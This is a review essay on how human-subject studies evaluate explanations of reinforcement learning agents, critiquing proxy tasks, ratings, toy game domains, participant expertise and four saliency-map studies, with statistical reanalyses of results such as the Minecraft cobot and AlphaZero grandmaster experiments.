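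Participants also rated whether the "explainable agent" would be useful to them and improve their performance, which the prediction test didn't measure. A passenger may reasonably find a readable paragraph more useful than a diagram, because passengers don't need to predict lane changes. In that case, the ratings and scores differ partly because they measure the explanation's usefulness for different purposes. Like the ratings, the prediction score is a proxy for whether an explanation helps in use.

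Ratings and performance sometimes improve together. Boggess and colleagues found that their explanations of robot teams improved both compared with older explanations, although the older ones lacked information that participants needed. But in the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people were about as satisfied with placebo explanations as with explanations that helped them. A high rating therefore doesn't show how much an explanation helped, or whether it helped at all.

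### The case for proxy tasks and ratings

Buçinca and colleagues accept one argument for proxy tasks, which is that the expense of realistic experiments could slow the field down. In their own study, though, the difference in cost was small. They paid $400 for the prediction task (200 people at $2 each) and $565 for the decision task (113 people at $5 each). The main difference between the tasks was that participants predicted the AI's decision in the first and made their own in the second. The cost argument is much stronger when a realistic test needs professional fraud analysts, or developers who spend days looking for a fault.

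Proxy tasks also have known answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of language models, argues that this is useful because in real use the reason for a model's behaviour is unknown, so nobody may be able to check whether an explanation is right. A test with known answers can at least show whether a tool is reliable on questions of the same form. The paper adds that such a test is only as good as the overlap between its questions and those people really use the tool to answer. In the Ms Pac-Man study, the researchers knew the right answer every time because they set the goals themselves.

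Supporters can also argue that people must be able to predict a system before they can use it well, so a method that fails a prediction test is not worth testing further. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* treats understanding as a step before appropriate reliance and good decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue, however, that being able to predict a model's output is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for making better decisions with it.

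Which of them is right depends on how the explanation will be used. A person who cooks with an agent in a small kitchen has to anticipate its moves, so predicting its next action is close to the real task. Someone who supervises a delivery robot needs to notice its mistakes. If the robot's explanation is that the door ahead is open, and the supervisor can see that it is shut, the explanation has revealed a mistake. It would still wrongly fail a prediction test if the supervisor could not have predicted the robot's route. Researchers should therefore use prediction tests to screen out weak methods only when the intended use depends on prediction.

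The best argument for ratings is that people have to be willing to use an explanation before it can help them. This is one of Gyevnar and Towers's reasons for collecting ratings alongside objective measures. One participant in the self-driving study called the program "functionally useless" for the task. People who feel that way will probably stop reading the explanations, however good the average prediction score is. One of the fraud analysts said they stopped reading explanations that made no sense, and reviewed purchases faster as a result.

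Ratings can also reveal bad content when the raters know the subject. The fraud analysts rated the information they had much lower when the explanations consisted of random or irrelevant details, even though their decisions did not get measurably worse.

If researchers want to know whether people will adopt an explanation, they should collect satisfaction ratings while people do the intended task, since the food experiment shows that preferences can reverse between a proxy task and a real decision. Where an explanation appears only on request, as in the StarCraft study, they can also count how many people keep asking for it, which is a more direct sign of adoption than a score on a five-point scale.

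## Do results from simple games and novices carry over to real use?

Results from simple games and novices do not reliably carry over to real use. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), explanations of a robot helper in the video game Minecraft sped up less skilled players but slowed down more skilled ones. Testing only one group would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

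The effect of the setting is harder to measure because researchers rarely test the same explanation method in both a game and a real job. Of the 25 papers that Wells and Bednarz reviewed, only six tried an approach on more than one example, and all six stayed within one type of setting, such as several video games.

### The usual settings and participants

Sixteen of those 25 papers (64 per cent) used video games. Five used a gridworld, in which an agent moves between the squares of a grid, and four used robotics. Only two covered self-driving vehicles, although many papers mentioned them as a reason for the research. These counts include papers without user studies, and some papers fall into several groups. Pac-Man was the only game used in more than one paper, which makes results hard to compare.

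The review is from 2021, but simple settings remain common. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) write that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games (early console games like Ms Pac-Man).

| Study | Setting | Participants |
|---|---|---|
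| Madumal and colleagues | StarCraft II, reduced to four actions and nine variables | 120 online workers |
| Towers and colleagues | Ms Pac-Man | 100 people recruited online |
| Solomon and colleagues | Gridworld with coloured balls and lava; four actions, at most 70 steps | 280 people recruited online |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | Overcooked-AI, one kitchen layout, 80-second sessions | 38 people from a local academic community |

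Most participants are people researchers can recruit quickly. Online workers at least vary in age (the average in the gridworld study was 41), but all the players in the Minecraft experiment were between 18 and 23.

### What a toy domain leaves out

A toy domain is a small or simplified environment that researchers use in place of a real application. Among other things, it removes the long horizon, which is the large number of steps over which an agent's choices play out. The clips in the StarCraft study lasted 75 seconds in total. That would cover nearly all of an 80-second cooking session, but only about a quarter of one per cent of a warehouse robot's eight-hour shift. A policy summary that works well for the cooking session might therefore miss most of what the robot does.

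Toy domains also have few features. The reduced StarCraft game has nine variables, which form 36 pairs that might interact. By contrast, Gajcin and colleagues generated counterfactual explanations for a simulated bike-sharing system, in which an agent moves bikes between five stations to prevent shortages. Its state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station, and these form 703 pairs.

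The bike-sharing agent also has many more actions. It chooses a source, a destination and up to ten bikes, which gives as many as 250 combinations. A counterfactual explanation might therefore show a state in which the agent only moves six bikes instead of seven. This problem rarely arises in a game where the agent chooses between left and right.

Generating the explanations also became difficult, even though this system is only a five-station simulation. Three of the four methods took between 35 and 191 seconds on average per explanation, which is too slow for an operator who needs to react. The fourth took less than a millisecond after hours of training, but 18 per cent of its counterfactuals broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold.

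Many real machines need continuous control. A steering wheel can turn to any angle, so researchers can't list every possible action in a prediction test. Gyevnar and Towers suggest offering a selection of actions, but the selection determines how hard the question is. If the options are hard left, straight on and hard right, most people can answer by looking at the road.

Mistakes in a game have minor consequences. In the gridworld study, participants could lose at most a £1 bonus by trusting a bad agent. A mistake with a real machine can injure someone, so its operator may read explanations more carefully than a paid volunteer would. But an operator who expects blame for overruling the machine may defer to it more. It isn't obvious which way higher stakes would shift the results, so researchers can't correct for them.

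Finally, a toy domain requires almost no prior knowledge. Solomon and colleagues told participants what everything was worth: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step. After a short tutorial, everyone knew enough to judge the agent. Nobody can learn intensive care medicine from a short tutorial, and a doctor may reject an explanation for reasons that a novice would never think of.

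### When people already know the game

Familiar games also bias evaluations, because people can guess what an agent will do from how they would play. For example, anyone who knows Ms Pac-Man expects her to run from a ghost even without an explanation.

Suppose an explanation corrects half of the mistakes people would otherwise make. In a familiar game, where they already predict 80 per cent of the agent's moves, their accuracy rises to 90 per cent. In an unfamiliar one, it might rise from 40 to 70 per cent. The explanation is equally good in both games, but the gain in percentage points is three times as large in the second. Researchers can measure how much people guess correctly by including a group without explanations, but the familiar game still leaves less room for improvement.

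Guessing what an agent will do works only while the agent plays like a person. Wells and Bednarz describe an analysis by Stamper and Moore in which agents playing Space Invaders behaved much like expert humans, keeping the invaders in a square formation and shooting the right-most ones first to slow their advance. In the other games studied, the agents' strategies differed more from human play. Wells and Bednarz also mention hide-and-seek agents that exploited the simulated physics to get past walls the designers had thought impassable.

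Developers most need explanations for surprising behaviour, but a test made up of ordinary moments in a familiar game will contain little of it. An explanation that only described sensible human play would do well in such a test. Gyevnar and Towers suggest including agents whose goals seem irrational to people, and the Ms Pac-Man goal identification study included one that tried to lose a life.

### The Minecraft experiment

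Paleja and colleagues tested explanations while people worked with an agent. Players had to build a four-level house from 89 objects as quickly as possible. The robot helper, or "cobot", could gather wood and stone, make some tools and materials, and leave its surplus in a shared chest, but could not build. Players could see the cobot's view of the world in a corner of the screen but could not talk to it.

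The cobot followed small decision trees. One tree guessed whether the player was building, chopping or crafting, and another used this guess to choose the cobot's next job. The experiment compared three displays:

- no explanation
- a status message, which was a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood"
- the decision tree itself, with the branches that led to the current choice highlighted

In a preliminary study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. The researchers interrupted them every two minutes to ask what was happening, how the cobot made its decisions and what it would do next. Explanations did not improve answers about what was happening, which people could already see. The status message and the tree both improved answers about how the cobot made decisions, and the tree helped more (p < 0.05). Only the tree significantly improved predictions of the cobot's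 behaviour compared with no explanation (p < 0.05).

The tree did not also produce the best teamwork in the main experiment, which suggests that better understanding does not always lead to better teamwork. The thirty participants all had at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. Each built the house alone, then built it three more times with the cobot, once with each display, in random order. The researchers told them they were working with three different cobots, although all three followed the same rules. Half of the players saw only how the cobot chose its jobs, and the other half also saw its guess about what they were doing.

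The time players took to build the house alone strongly predicted how quickly they finished it with the cobot (p < 0.001). The solo times seemed to fall into two clusters, so the researchers called the 13 slower players novices and the 17 faster ones experts.

Novices finished faster with the status message than with no explanation or with the decision tree (both p < 0.05). The tree gave them no significant benefit over no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without (p < 0.05), and were slower when they also saw the cobot's guess about their actions (p < 0.05).

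Across both groups combined, players rated the cobot with the tree as more intelligent, closer to them and a better partner than the cobot without explanations, even though the experts built more slowly with the tree.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading the display distracted experts from a task they could already do well. They had tuned the cobot in a pilot study to be highly cooperative, so experts may have found its behaviour easy to anticipate without help. The extra delay with the fuller display supports the idea that it distracted them. But players did not report a significantly different workload with any of the displays, so the evidence for distraction is indirect.

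### How far to trust the Minecraft result

The main weakness is that the researchers decided to divide the players after looking at the data. They used solo building times, which the explanations could not have affected, and this is much better than dividing players by how well they did with the cobot. But the researchers were still free to choose the number of groups and the boundary between them, and the reported p-values don't account for this.

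For novices, the researchers compared each type of explanation with none, but for experts they combined the two types. The reported statistics imply p ≈ 0.044 for the experts' delay, so a slightly different boundary between novices and experts might have made it non-significant. The researchers also reported no test of whether explanations affected the two groups differently, which is the claim that matters most. A simple alternative would have been to keep all 30 players together and test whether the effect of explanations changed steadily with solo building time.

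Practice may have added some noise. Players could see the three displays in six orders, and 13 people can't divide evenly among them. If more novices saw the status message late, practice would make it look better. The cobot was also the same every time, so what players learned about it in one round could reduce the value of an explanation in the next.

The researchers wrote the cobot's trees by hand, with four end points each, so it was not a reinforcement learning agent. They offered the trees as stand-ins for the readable policies that learning methods can produce. Fernandes and Sardinha object that this gives researchers complete control over what the explanations contain and avoids the problem of explaining learned behaviour. A player can take in a tree with four end points at a glance, but a learned tree ten levels deep could have 1,024 end points.

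The experiment is good evidence that explanations can help some users and hinder others, but weak evidence about where the line between those groups falls or how large the effects are. Participants in Fernandes and Sardinha's study, who were mostly experienced gamers, also tended to score lower with explanations, though not significantly.

If the effects have opposite signs for novices and experts, a study's result depends on who takes part. For example, a hypothetical status message could save a novice 60 seconds but delay an expert by 45.

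| Participants | Average effect of the message |
|---|---|
| Novices only | 60 seconds faster |
| 13 novices and 17 experts | 0.5 seconds faster |
| 10 per cent novices | 34.5 seconds slower |

In the mixed sample, explanations would appear to have no effect, even though they affect every participant. A larger sample would not fix this unless the researchers also measured skill.

### Expertise in the task, in games and in AI

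"Novice" and "expert" can refer to at least three kinds of expertise. Task expertise is knowledge of the job the agent does or helps with, such as treating patients or playing chess. Gaming expertise is being quick with the controls and used to following several things on a screen. AI expertise includes being able to read a decision tree or knowing what an expected reward is.

These abilities don't always go together. An intensive care doctor may never have seen a Q-value, and a machine learning engineer may be bad at Ms Pac-Man. The Minecraft "novices" knew the game reasonably well but built slowly. Because the experiment divided players by speed, it can't show whether knowing the task, handling the controls or having a good plan made explanations unnecessary.

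Each ability probably affects how people use explanations in a different way. People with task expertise have less to learn from an explanation of ordinary behaviour, but they are better at noticing when an explanation is wrong. Gaming expertise mostly affects whether people have time to read the explanation. AI expertise affects whether they understand its format. In the self-driving study by Tambwekar and Gombolay, the decision tree's advantage over plain text was smaller among people with little computer science experience. A researcher who records only "years of gaming" or only "familiarity with AI" may miss the ability that matters.

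### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A study of novices can also miss a benefit that only specialists can get. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four current or former world chess champions new ideas from AlphaZero. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

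The researchers looked for patterns in the network's activity that separated the continuations AlphaZero preferred from worse ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the activity at step t of a preferred line of play, and z⁻ₜ the activity at the same step of a worse line. They searched for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

They called each v a concept and found chess positions that fitted it. They then kept only the concepts that they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

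Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles from three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, with no written explanation, and attempted new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
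| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error can't be that small. People gain or lose whole puzzles, so with these counts it must be at least about 0.32. At 0.32, the average gain would still be significant (p ≈ 0.02), but a test that counts only whether scores on each concept rose or fell gives p ≈ 0.11.

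The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The grandmasters may have improved because they learned the concepts, but they may also have warmed up or realised that the puzzles rewarded strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues mention this last possibility and argue that elite players are less prone to it, since they look for unusual ideas anyway. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but each test had only four puzzles per concept, so the second set could well have been easier by chance.

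The experiments on teaching the concepts to other neural networks had a suitable control. Networks that studied examples of a concept improved more than networks that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The experiment with grandmasters had no such control, so studying AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions might have helped them just as much.

Still, this experiment would not have worked with ordinary online workers. One of the grandmasters failed all 12 first puzzles, and a novice would probably have failed nearly all of them both before and after the lesson. That null result would not have shown whether AlphaZero's ideas can help a strong player. The grandmasters could also learn directly from sequences of moves, while Schut and colleagues think other people might need to be taught differently.

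### Doctors who improved on poor advice

Specialists can also make good use of advice that is often wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system with 228 US critical care physicians. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The system compared each patient with similar past patients, estimated the risk of death under 12 treatment plans and recommended the plan with the lowest risk.

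This system was not a reinforcement learning agent, and the experiment compared ways of presenting advice rather than explanations of it. The results are still relevant because treating sepsis involves a series of decisions and the users knew the field well.

The researchers first checked the system against the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations scored better than the original doctors' decisions on an estimate that combined survival with changes in the severity of illness. But the advantage disappeared for some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. This would not have shown up in a test of mainly easy cases, just as an agent's faults may not show up in easy game states.

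In the experiment, each physician treated up to six complex patients described on screen. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment. Each physician saw one type of advice for every patient except one, chosen at random, for whom they saw no advice.

| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
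| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three types of advice made a significant difference compared with no advice, although the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077). The single recommendation was significantly better than the list of options to avoid (p = 0.002).

The physicians with a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment next to the recommended one on a grid of fluid and vasopressor doses, and these treatments were much more likely to be among the best than those further away. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. But bad advice still influenced them. They chose the exact treatment the system recommended in 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 8.0 per cent when they could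 not see the recommendation, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

Someone without medical training could only accept the recommendation or guess. Following the single recommendation led to the best treatment less than a third of the time, so it might well have looked like one of the worst formats in a test with novices, but physicians got better results with it than with the other two formats.

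Sivaraman and colleagues used written cases, and physicians typically spent less than two minutes on each. Other researchers have tried to make the setting more like a real ward. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), physicians examined a mannequin in a simulation suite while an experimenter played the bedside nurse and asked for a prescription for the next hour. Some of the AI's recommendations were deliberately unsafe. This design lets researchers study serious mistakes without endangering anyone, although the physicians still know the patient is a mannequin.

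*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) also tested explanations of a real reinforcement learning system on doctors. The system, the AI Clinician, learned to suggest sepsis doses from the records of 17,083 patients. Some of the 24 test cases were chosen because both suggested doses agreed with what human doctors had done, and others because only one did. This mix reduces the risk that doctors seem to understand the system simply because it agrees with them. But a medical setting doesn't guarantee a realistic agent. The AI Clinician sorts every patient into one of 750 states, so it can't distinguish between patients who share a state, even when a doctor would treat them differently.

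### When simple settings and novices are the better choice

Toy domains, like proxy tasks, can have known answers, which matters because even specialists can disagree about what is best. In the sepsis study, physicians without advice collectively chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each patient, and the researchers had to rely on the judgment of five experts. Solomon and colleagues set the rewards themselves, so they could calculate which of two gridworld agents scored better across 18 boards.

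Simple settings also give researchers control. Solomon and colleagues trained six agents with different preferences, so that participants' corrections sometimes led to a worse agent. This let them test whether people noticed harmful changes. Researchers could not repeat this test with real patients, because they would have to deliberately make a hospital's system worse.

Another argument for toy domains is that an explanation that fails in a simple setting will also fail in a complex one, which is often a reasonable inference. If people can't work out an agent's goal in Ms Pac-Man from a saliency map, there is little reason to expect them to do better with an agent that runs a power station. But the inference doesn't hold when the simple setting leaves nothing to explain. An expert Minecraft player may not need to be told what a helpful cobot will do next, but might still need an explanation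 from a less predictable machine.

Novices are the right participants when the public is the intended audience. Gyevnar and Towers note that an explanation designed for debugging may help a researcher without helping an ordinary user decide how far to trust the agent. For a domestic robot that learns from its owner's corrections, varied adults recruited online are a better sample than machine learning engineers, but they would be the wrong sample for a tool that helps those engineers find faults.

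Owners don't remain novices, though. The gridworld study took a typical participant about 25 minutes, while someone may keep a domestic robot for years. The Minecraft experiment compared different people rather than following the same people over time, but it suggests that a message that helps in the first week could later distract an owner who knows the robot's habits.

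## Can these weaknesses account for the null and contradictory results?

These weaknesses account for many of the results, but not all. Small samples and mismatched tasks explain much of the disagreement between studies of the same kind of explanation. They don't explain why one kind of explanation fails in an experiment sensitive enough to detect the benefit of another, as has happened with saliency maps.

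### What each account predicts

A weak study and a useless explanation can both produce a null result, so a single null result isn't enough to identify the cause. But the possible causes would produce different patterns across studies.

| Possible cause | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Small samples | Scattered nulls, exaggerated benefits among the significant results, and clearer effects as samples grow |
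| Poor proxy tasks and ratings | Measures that disagree for the same people and the same explanations |
| Weak baselines | Benefits that shrink as the control condition improves |
| Mixed expertise | Opposite effects in different groups, which can average out to nothing |
| Explanations that don't help | Nulls that persist with larger samples, better tasks and fairer controls |

Weak baselines are mainly a reason to doubt positive results, because a control can hide an explanation's benefit only if it gives people something equally useful.

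Null and contradictory results can have several causes at once. If an explanation has a real but small benefit, most small studies will miss it, and larger ones will find a benefit that few users would notice.

### Four studies of saliency maps

Saliency maps for game-playing agents are a good test case because several teams have tested them with people, and the results range from large gains to large losses.

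Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. If I is the original image and I′ the blurred one, the importance of the patch is

½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π stands for the numbers from which the agent chooses its action. They trained two agents to play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. One agent could use "hint pixels", dots at the top of the screen that encoded the move a stronger agent would make. The other saw random dots, so it had to learn from the game itself. The two played almost identically. Students watched clips of both agents without maps, then the same clips with maps, and answered questions after each viewing.

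Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, hid whole objects instead of patches. An object's importance is Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a), where s₀ is the same screen without the object. A positive value means the agent expects more reward with the object there. Participants watched a clip of Ms Pac-Man and predicted her next move. Before answering, half saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw three maps.

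Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, thought that both types of map highlighted too much. Removing a queen from a chessboard changes the value of nearly every move, so the queen looks important even if it has nothing to do with the move in question. Their method, SARFA, calculates two quantities for each piece it removes. Δp is the fall in the chosen move's share of the agent's preference. K is a measure of how little the preferences among the other moves have changed, and it runs from 0 to 1. The importance of the piece is

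S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

For example, if removing a knight cuts the chosen move's probability from 0.6 to 0.2 and leaves the relative preferences among the other moves unchanged, then Δp = 0.4, K = 1 and S ≈ 0.57. If the removal also changes those preferences, so that K = 0.25, S falls to about 0.31. Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps helped chess players solve puzzles.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, made maps by tracing the network's score for the chosen action back to the parts of the image that contributed most to it. They laid these maps over video summaries of three Ms Pac-Man agents with different rewards. Half of the participants saw summaries of important moments and half saw summaries of randomly chosen moments, and half of each group also saw the maps.

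| Study | People | Task | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | 31 students | Say which of two Breakout agents has the more robust strategy | The same clips without maps, always shown first | Correct choices rose from 35.5% to 58.1% |
| Iyer and colleagues | 40 people recruited from a university | Predict Ms Pac-Man's next move in 10 clips | Screenshots instead of maps | 58.0% correct with maps, 56.5% with screenshots |
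| Puri and colleagues | 40 chess players of intermediate to strong club level | Solve 15 chess puzzles | No map, or one of the two older types | 72.4% with SARFA, 56.7% with no map, 40.8% with Greydanus's type, 24.6% with Iyer's type |
| Huber and colleagues | 133 online workers | Identify the objects that matter to each agent; choose the better of two agents | The same summaries without maps | No significant gain on either task |

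The Breakout result is less certain than it looks. Eleven students chose the right agent before they saw the maps and 18 did afterwards, but Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test, and these totals aren't enough to determine whether the change is significant. By an exact test, it is significant if at most one student switched away from the right answer, but not if two or more did. Everyone also saw the maps second, after watching the clips once and answering the same question.

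Even so, the maps probably caused most of the change. Students generally said they had switched because one agent was attending to "the green dots", and 21 of the 31 identified the hint pixels as that agent's main source of information.

Puri and colleagues don't report a significance test either. If their 600 answers were divided evenly among the four conditions and were independent, SARFA's advantage over no map would be significant (p ≈ 0.004). But the same players and puzzles recur, so the true p-value is probably higher. Puri and colleagues also describe Iyer's type of map as marginally better than none, but in their table of results, players with these maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without a map and took 25 seconds longer over each.

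The chess experiment also didn't test whether people understood an agent. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a chess program that at the time relied on search and hand-written rules, not reinforcement learning. Such maps can give people a strong hint when they solve a puzzle. In one example, Stockfish sacrifices its queen, and the map highlights the queen and the rook and bishop that will deliver checkmate.

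### A review that reports a benefit

Wells and Bednarz describe the study by Iyer and colleagues differently. They report that participants who had the object saliency maps "performed significantly better on the tasks" of explaining the Ms Pac-Man agent's behaviour and predicting its next action.

For prediction, this is wrong according to the preprint by Iyer and colleagues. The difference between 58.0 and 56.5 per cent was not significant, and they conclude that maps and screenshots were equally helpful. Huber and colleagues also read the study as showing no clear advantage for maps. (Wells and Bednarz cite the version in the conference proceedings, so a difference between versions is possible but seems unlikely.)

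The study's other task could not have shown an advantage for the maps, because nobody did it without them. All 40 participants watched clips and judged whether a set of maps came from the same clip. They were right 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Their accuracy rose significantly between the first and second halves of the trials, from 56.5 to 65.5 per cent. Wells and Bednarz may have mistaken this improvement with practice for a benefit of the maps, although that is only a guess. Participants also wrote explanations in both tasks, but Iyer and colleagues report no test of whether those written with maps were better.

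"Equally helpful" is also a stronger claim than the data support. With 20 people per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of maps runs from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 9, so a modest benefit is still possible.

### Why the four results differ

The studies differ in their agents, maps, tasks, controls and participants, so comparing any two of them cannot isolate a single cause. Still, some differences are more plausible explanations for the null and contradictory results than others.

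The results most likely differ because only some maps gave people information they needed and couldn't get elsewhere. In Breakout, nobody could tell from the agents' play which one relied on the hint pixels, and the map highlighted those pixels. In chess, a good map narrowed down the pieces to consider. In Ms Pac-Man, people who want to know which of two agents will score more points can already watch them play, and a green glow around Ms Pac-Man adds little. This explanation fits all four studies, but it was inferred after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it by varying only the usefulness of the map's content.

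The choice of control could also produce a null result. In the prediction study, maps replaced the screenshots, whereas in the other three studies people saw maps in addition to the game. People given maps in the prediction study therefore learned which objects influenced the agent but could not see the walls or identify the objects. If the benefit and the loss were similar in size, the maps would appear to have no effect.

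The results for individual clips support this, as the effect of the maps varied significantly from clip to clip (p = 0.005). In one clip, Ms Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the people with screenshots expected her to go for the cherry, as a human player might, but 60 per cent of those with maps correctly predicted that she would continue down. In another clip, the screenshot group did better. No difference between the groups on a single clip would remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests, so it isn't clear which clips the maps helped with. But an average over familiar and surprising moves can evidently hide effects in both directions.

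The type of map also matters. Only Puri and colleagues compared several types on one task, and players' accuracy ranged from 72 per cent with the best to 25 per cent with the worst. Puri and colleagues suggest that Greydanus's type confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the solution. However, they designed SARFA and wrote their own version of Iyer's method, so a team without a stake in the result should repeat the comparison.

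A map that is good for one task may not be good for another. SARFA helped people solve chess puzzles, but when Towers and colleagues asked participants to use it to identify a Ms Pac-Man agent's goal, they were right only 22.5 per cent of the time, about the level of guessing. The two studies also differed in game, agent and participants, but the task is a plausible reason for the difference in results, since each map explains only one move.

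Expertise is harder to assess. The chess players knew their game well, while the online workers were mostly out of practice at Pac-Man and knew little about AI. People may need skill at chess to find a winning move from a few highlighted pieces. Since no study showed the same maps to skilled and unskilled players, the effect of expertise can't be separated from that of the task.

### An experiment that could have detected a benefit

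The study by Huber and colleagues is the most informative of the four because it shows that its methods could detect a benefit. With the same participants, tasks and scoring, it found a clear benefit from a different explanation, the summaries of important moments.

In one task, people watched a summary of each agent and selected up to three objects that mattered most to its strategy. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones.

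| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments: object score | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Important moments: object score | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Random moments: better agent chosen | 54% | 65% |
| Important moments: better agent chosen | 70% | 71% |

Showing people important moments instead of random ones raised the object score by 1 point without maps (p = 0.008) and by 1.82 points with them (p < 0.001). Maps made almost no difference when people saw important moments, and they seem to have lowered the score when people saw random ones. Huber and colleagues report p = 0.965 for a benefit with random moments, a value so high that it suggests a one-sided test. The equivalent two-sided value would be about 0.07, so the fall from 1.50 to 0.73 is close to significant evidence of harm.

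Averaging over the two types of summary leaves a comparison of about 65 people with maps and 65 without. A rough estimate from the reported confidence intervals is that maps changed the object score by d ≈ −0.2, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.6 to +0.1. This is good evidence against even a medium benefit on this task, so the small sample can't fully explain the null result.

The evidence on choosing the better agent is weaker. Maps raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average, but the interval runs from roughly −4 to +16, so a useful benefit could have gone undetected. The task wasn't too easy either, since people who saw random moments without maps did barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

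People's descriptions of the agents' strategies in their own words moved in the opposite direction to the object score. Those who saw important moments with maps scored 2.13 on this third measure, compared with 1.50 for those who saw them without maps (p = 0.088). More of the people with maps wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Ms Pac-Man. Huber and colleagues suggest that the object question failed to capture this kind of reasoning. If so, people learned something true from the maps about what the agents looked at, and the scored question missed it. We would expect poor proxies to disagree in this way, although the improvement in the descriptions may have been chance.

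### Maps that people can't follow

Most participants in the Ms Pac-Man study seem to have made little use of the maps. Fewer than a third of their written explanations for their answers mentioned the maps' green highlighting, even in the task where people referred to it most. One person wrote that it needed to be "bigger or more prominent". Some earlier studies had used still images, but here the highlighting changed as the video played, and participants may have found it too hard to follow both the game and the map.

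Others noticed the maps but misread them. In pilot studies, some people thought that an agent with widely spread attention must be good because it was considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. With a larger sample, researchers could measure the effect of this misunderstanding more precisely, but participants would still misread the maps.

People who know more about AI may avoid the mistake. Among participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those who saw important moments chose the better agent in 10 of 12 comparisons with maps and 8 of 15 without. But these figures come from only nine people, and Huber and colleagues had not planned the analysis. The result is consistent with opposite or unequal effects in different groups, as Paleja and colleagues reported for Minecraft players, but it is very weak evidence for such effects.

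### Maps that misdescribe the agent

A saliency map can also be easy to follow but lead to the wrong conclusion. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this without human participants by changing the game and checking whether the maps changed as people would expect.

In Breakout, good players knock a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind them. Saliency maps often highlight this tunnel. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways to test whether the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel and stayed equally strong, but its strength varied with the tunnel's position. The agent seems to have learned something about one part of the screen rather than about tunnels in general.

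They found a different problem in Amidar, a maze game in which the maps highlighted the displayed score. When they froze the number, made it count down or replaced it with random values, the agent played worse by differing amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. Someone looking at the maps could tell that the score mattered but not how the agent used it.

These results come from agents in two games and don't show that every map misleads. In the Breakout experiment by Greydanus and colleagues, the maps correctly showed that an agent relied on the hint pixels. Maps are more reliable evidence that an agent responds to part of the screen than of why it does. Finding the hint pixels only required knowing that the agent responded to them, which may be another reason the maps helped there.

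Researchers themselves tend to draw the stronger conclusion. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims were explanations of the behaviour, and only three of the 46 had further experimental support.

The maps in the study by Huber and colleagues also had a known flaw. When the researchers randomised the network layer by layer, the maps changed, but they didn't sufficiently reflect the final layers, which use what the network has detected to choose an action. The maps therefore couldn't reliably distinguish the reasons for one action from those for another. Better-designed user studies can't make up for missing information of this kind.

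### Do the nulls persist in larger bodies of evidence?

The usual way to check for a small benefit that individual studies failed to detect is to combine their results in a meta-analysis, which averages effect sizes and gives more weight to more precise studies. The four saliency studies aren't suitable for this, because an average of chess puzzles solved and robust agents identified would have no clear meaning.

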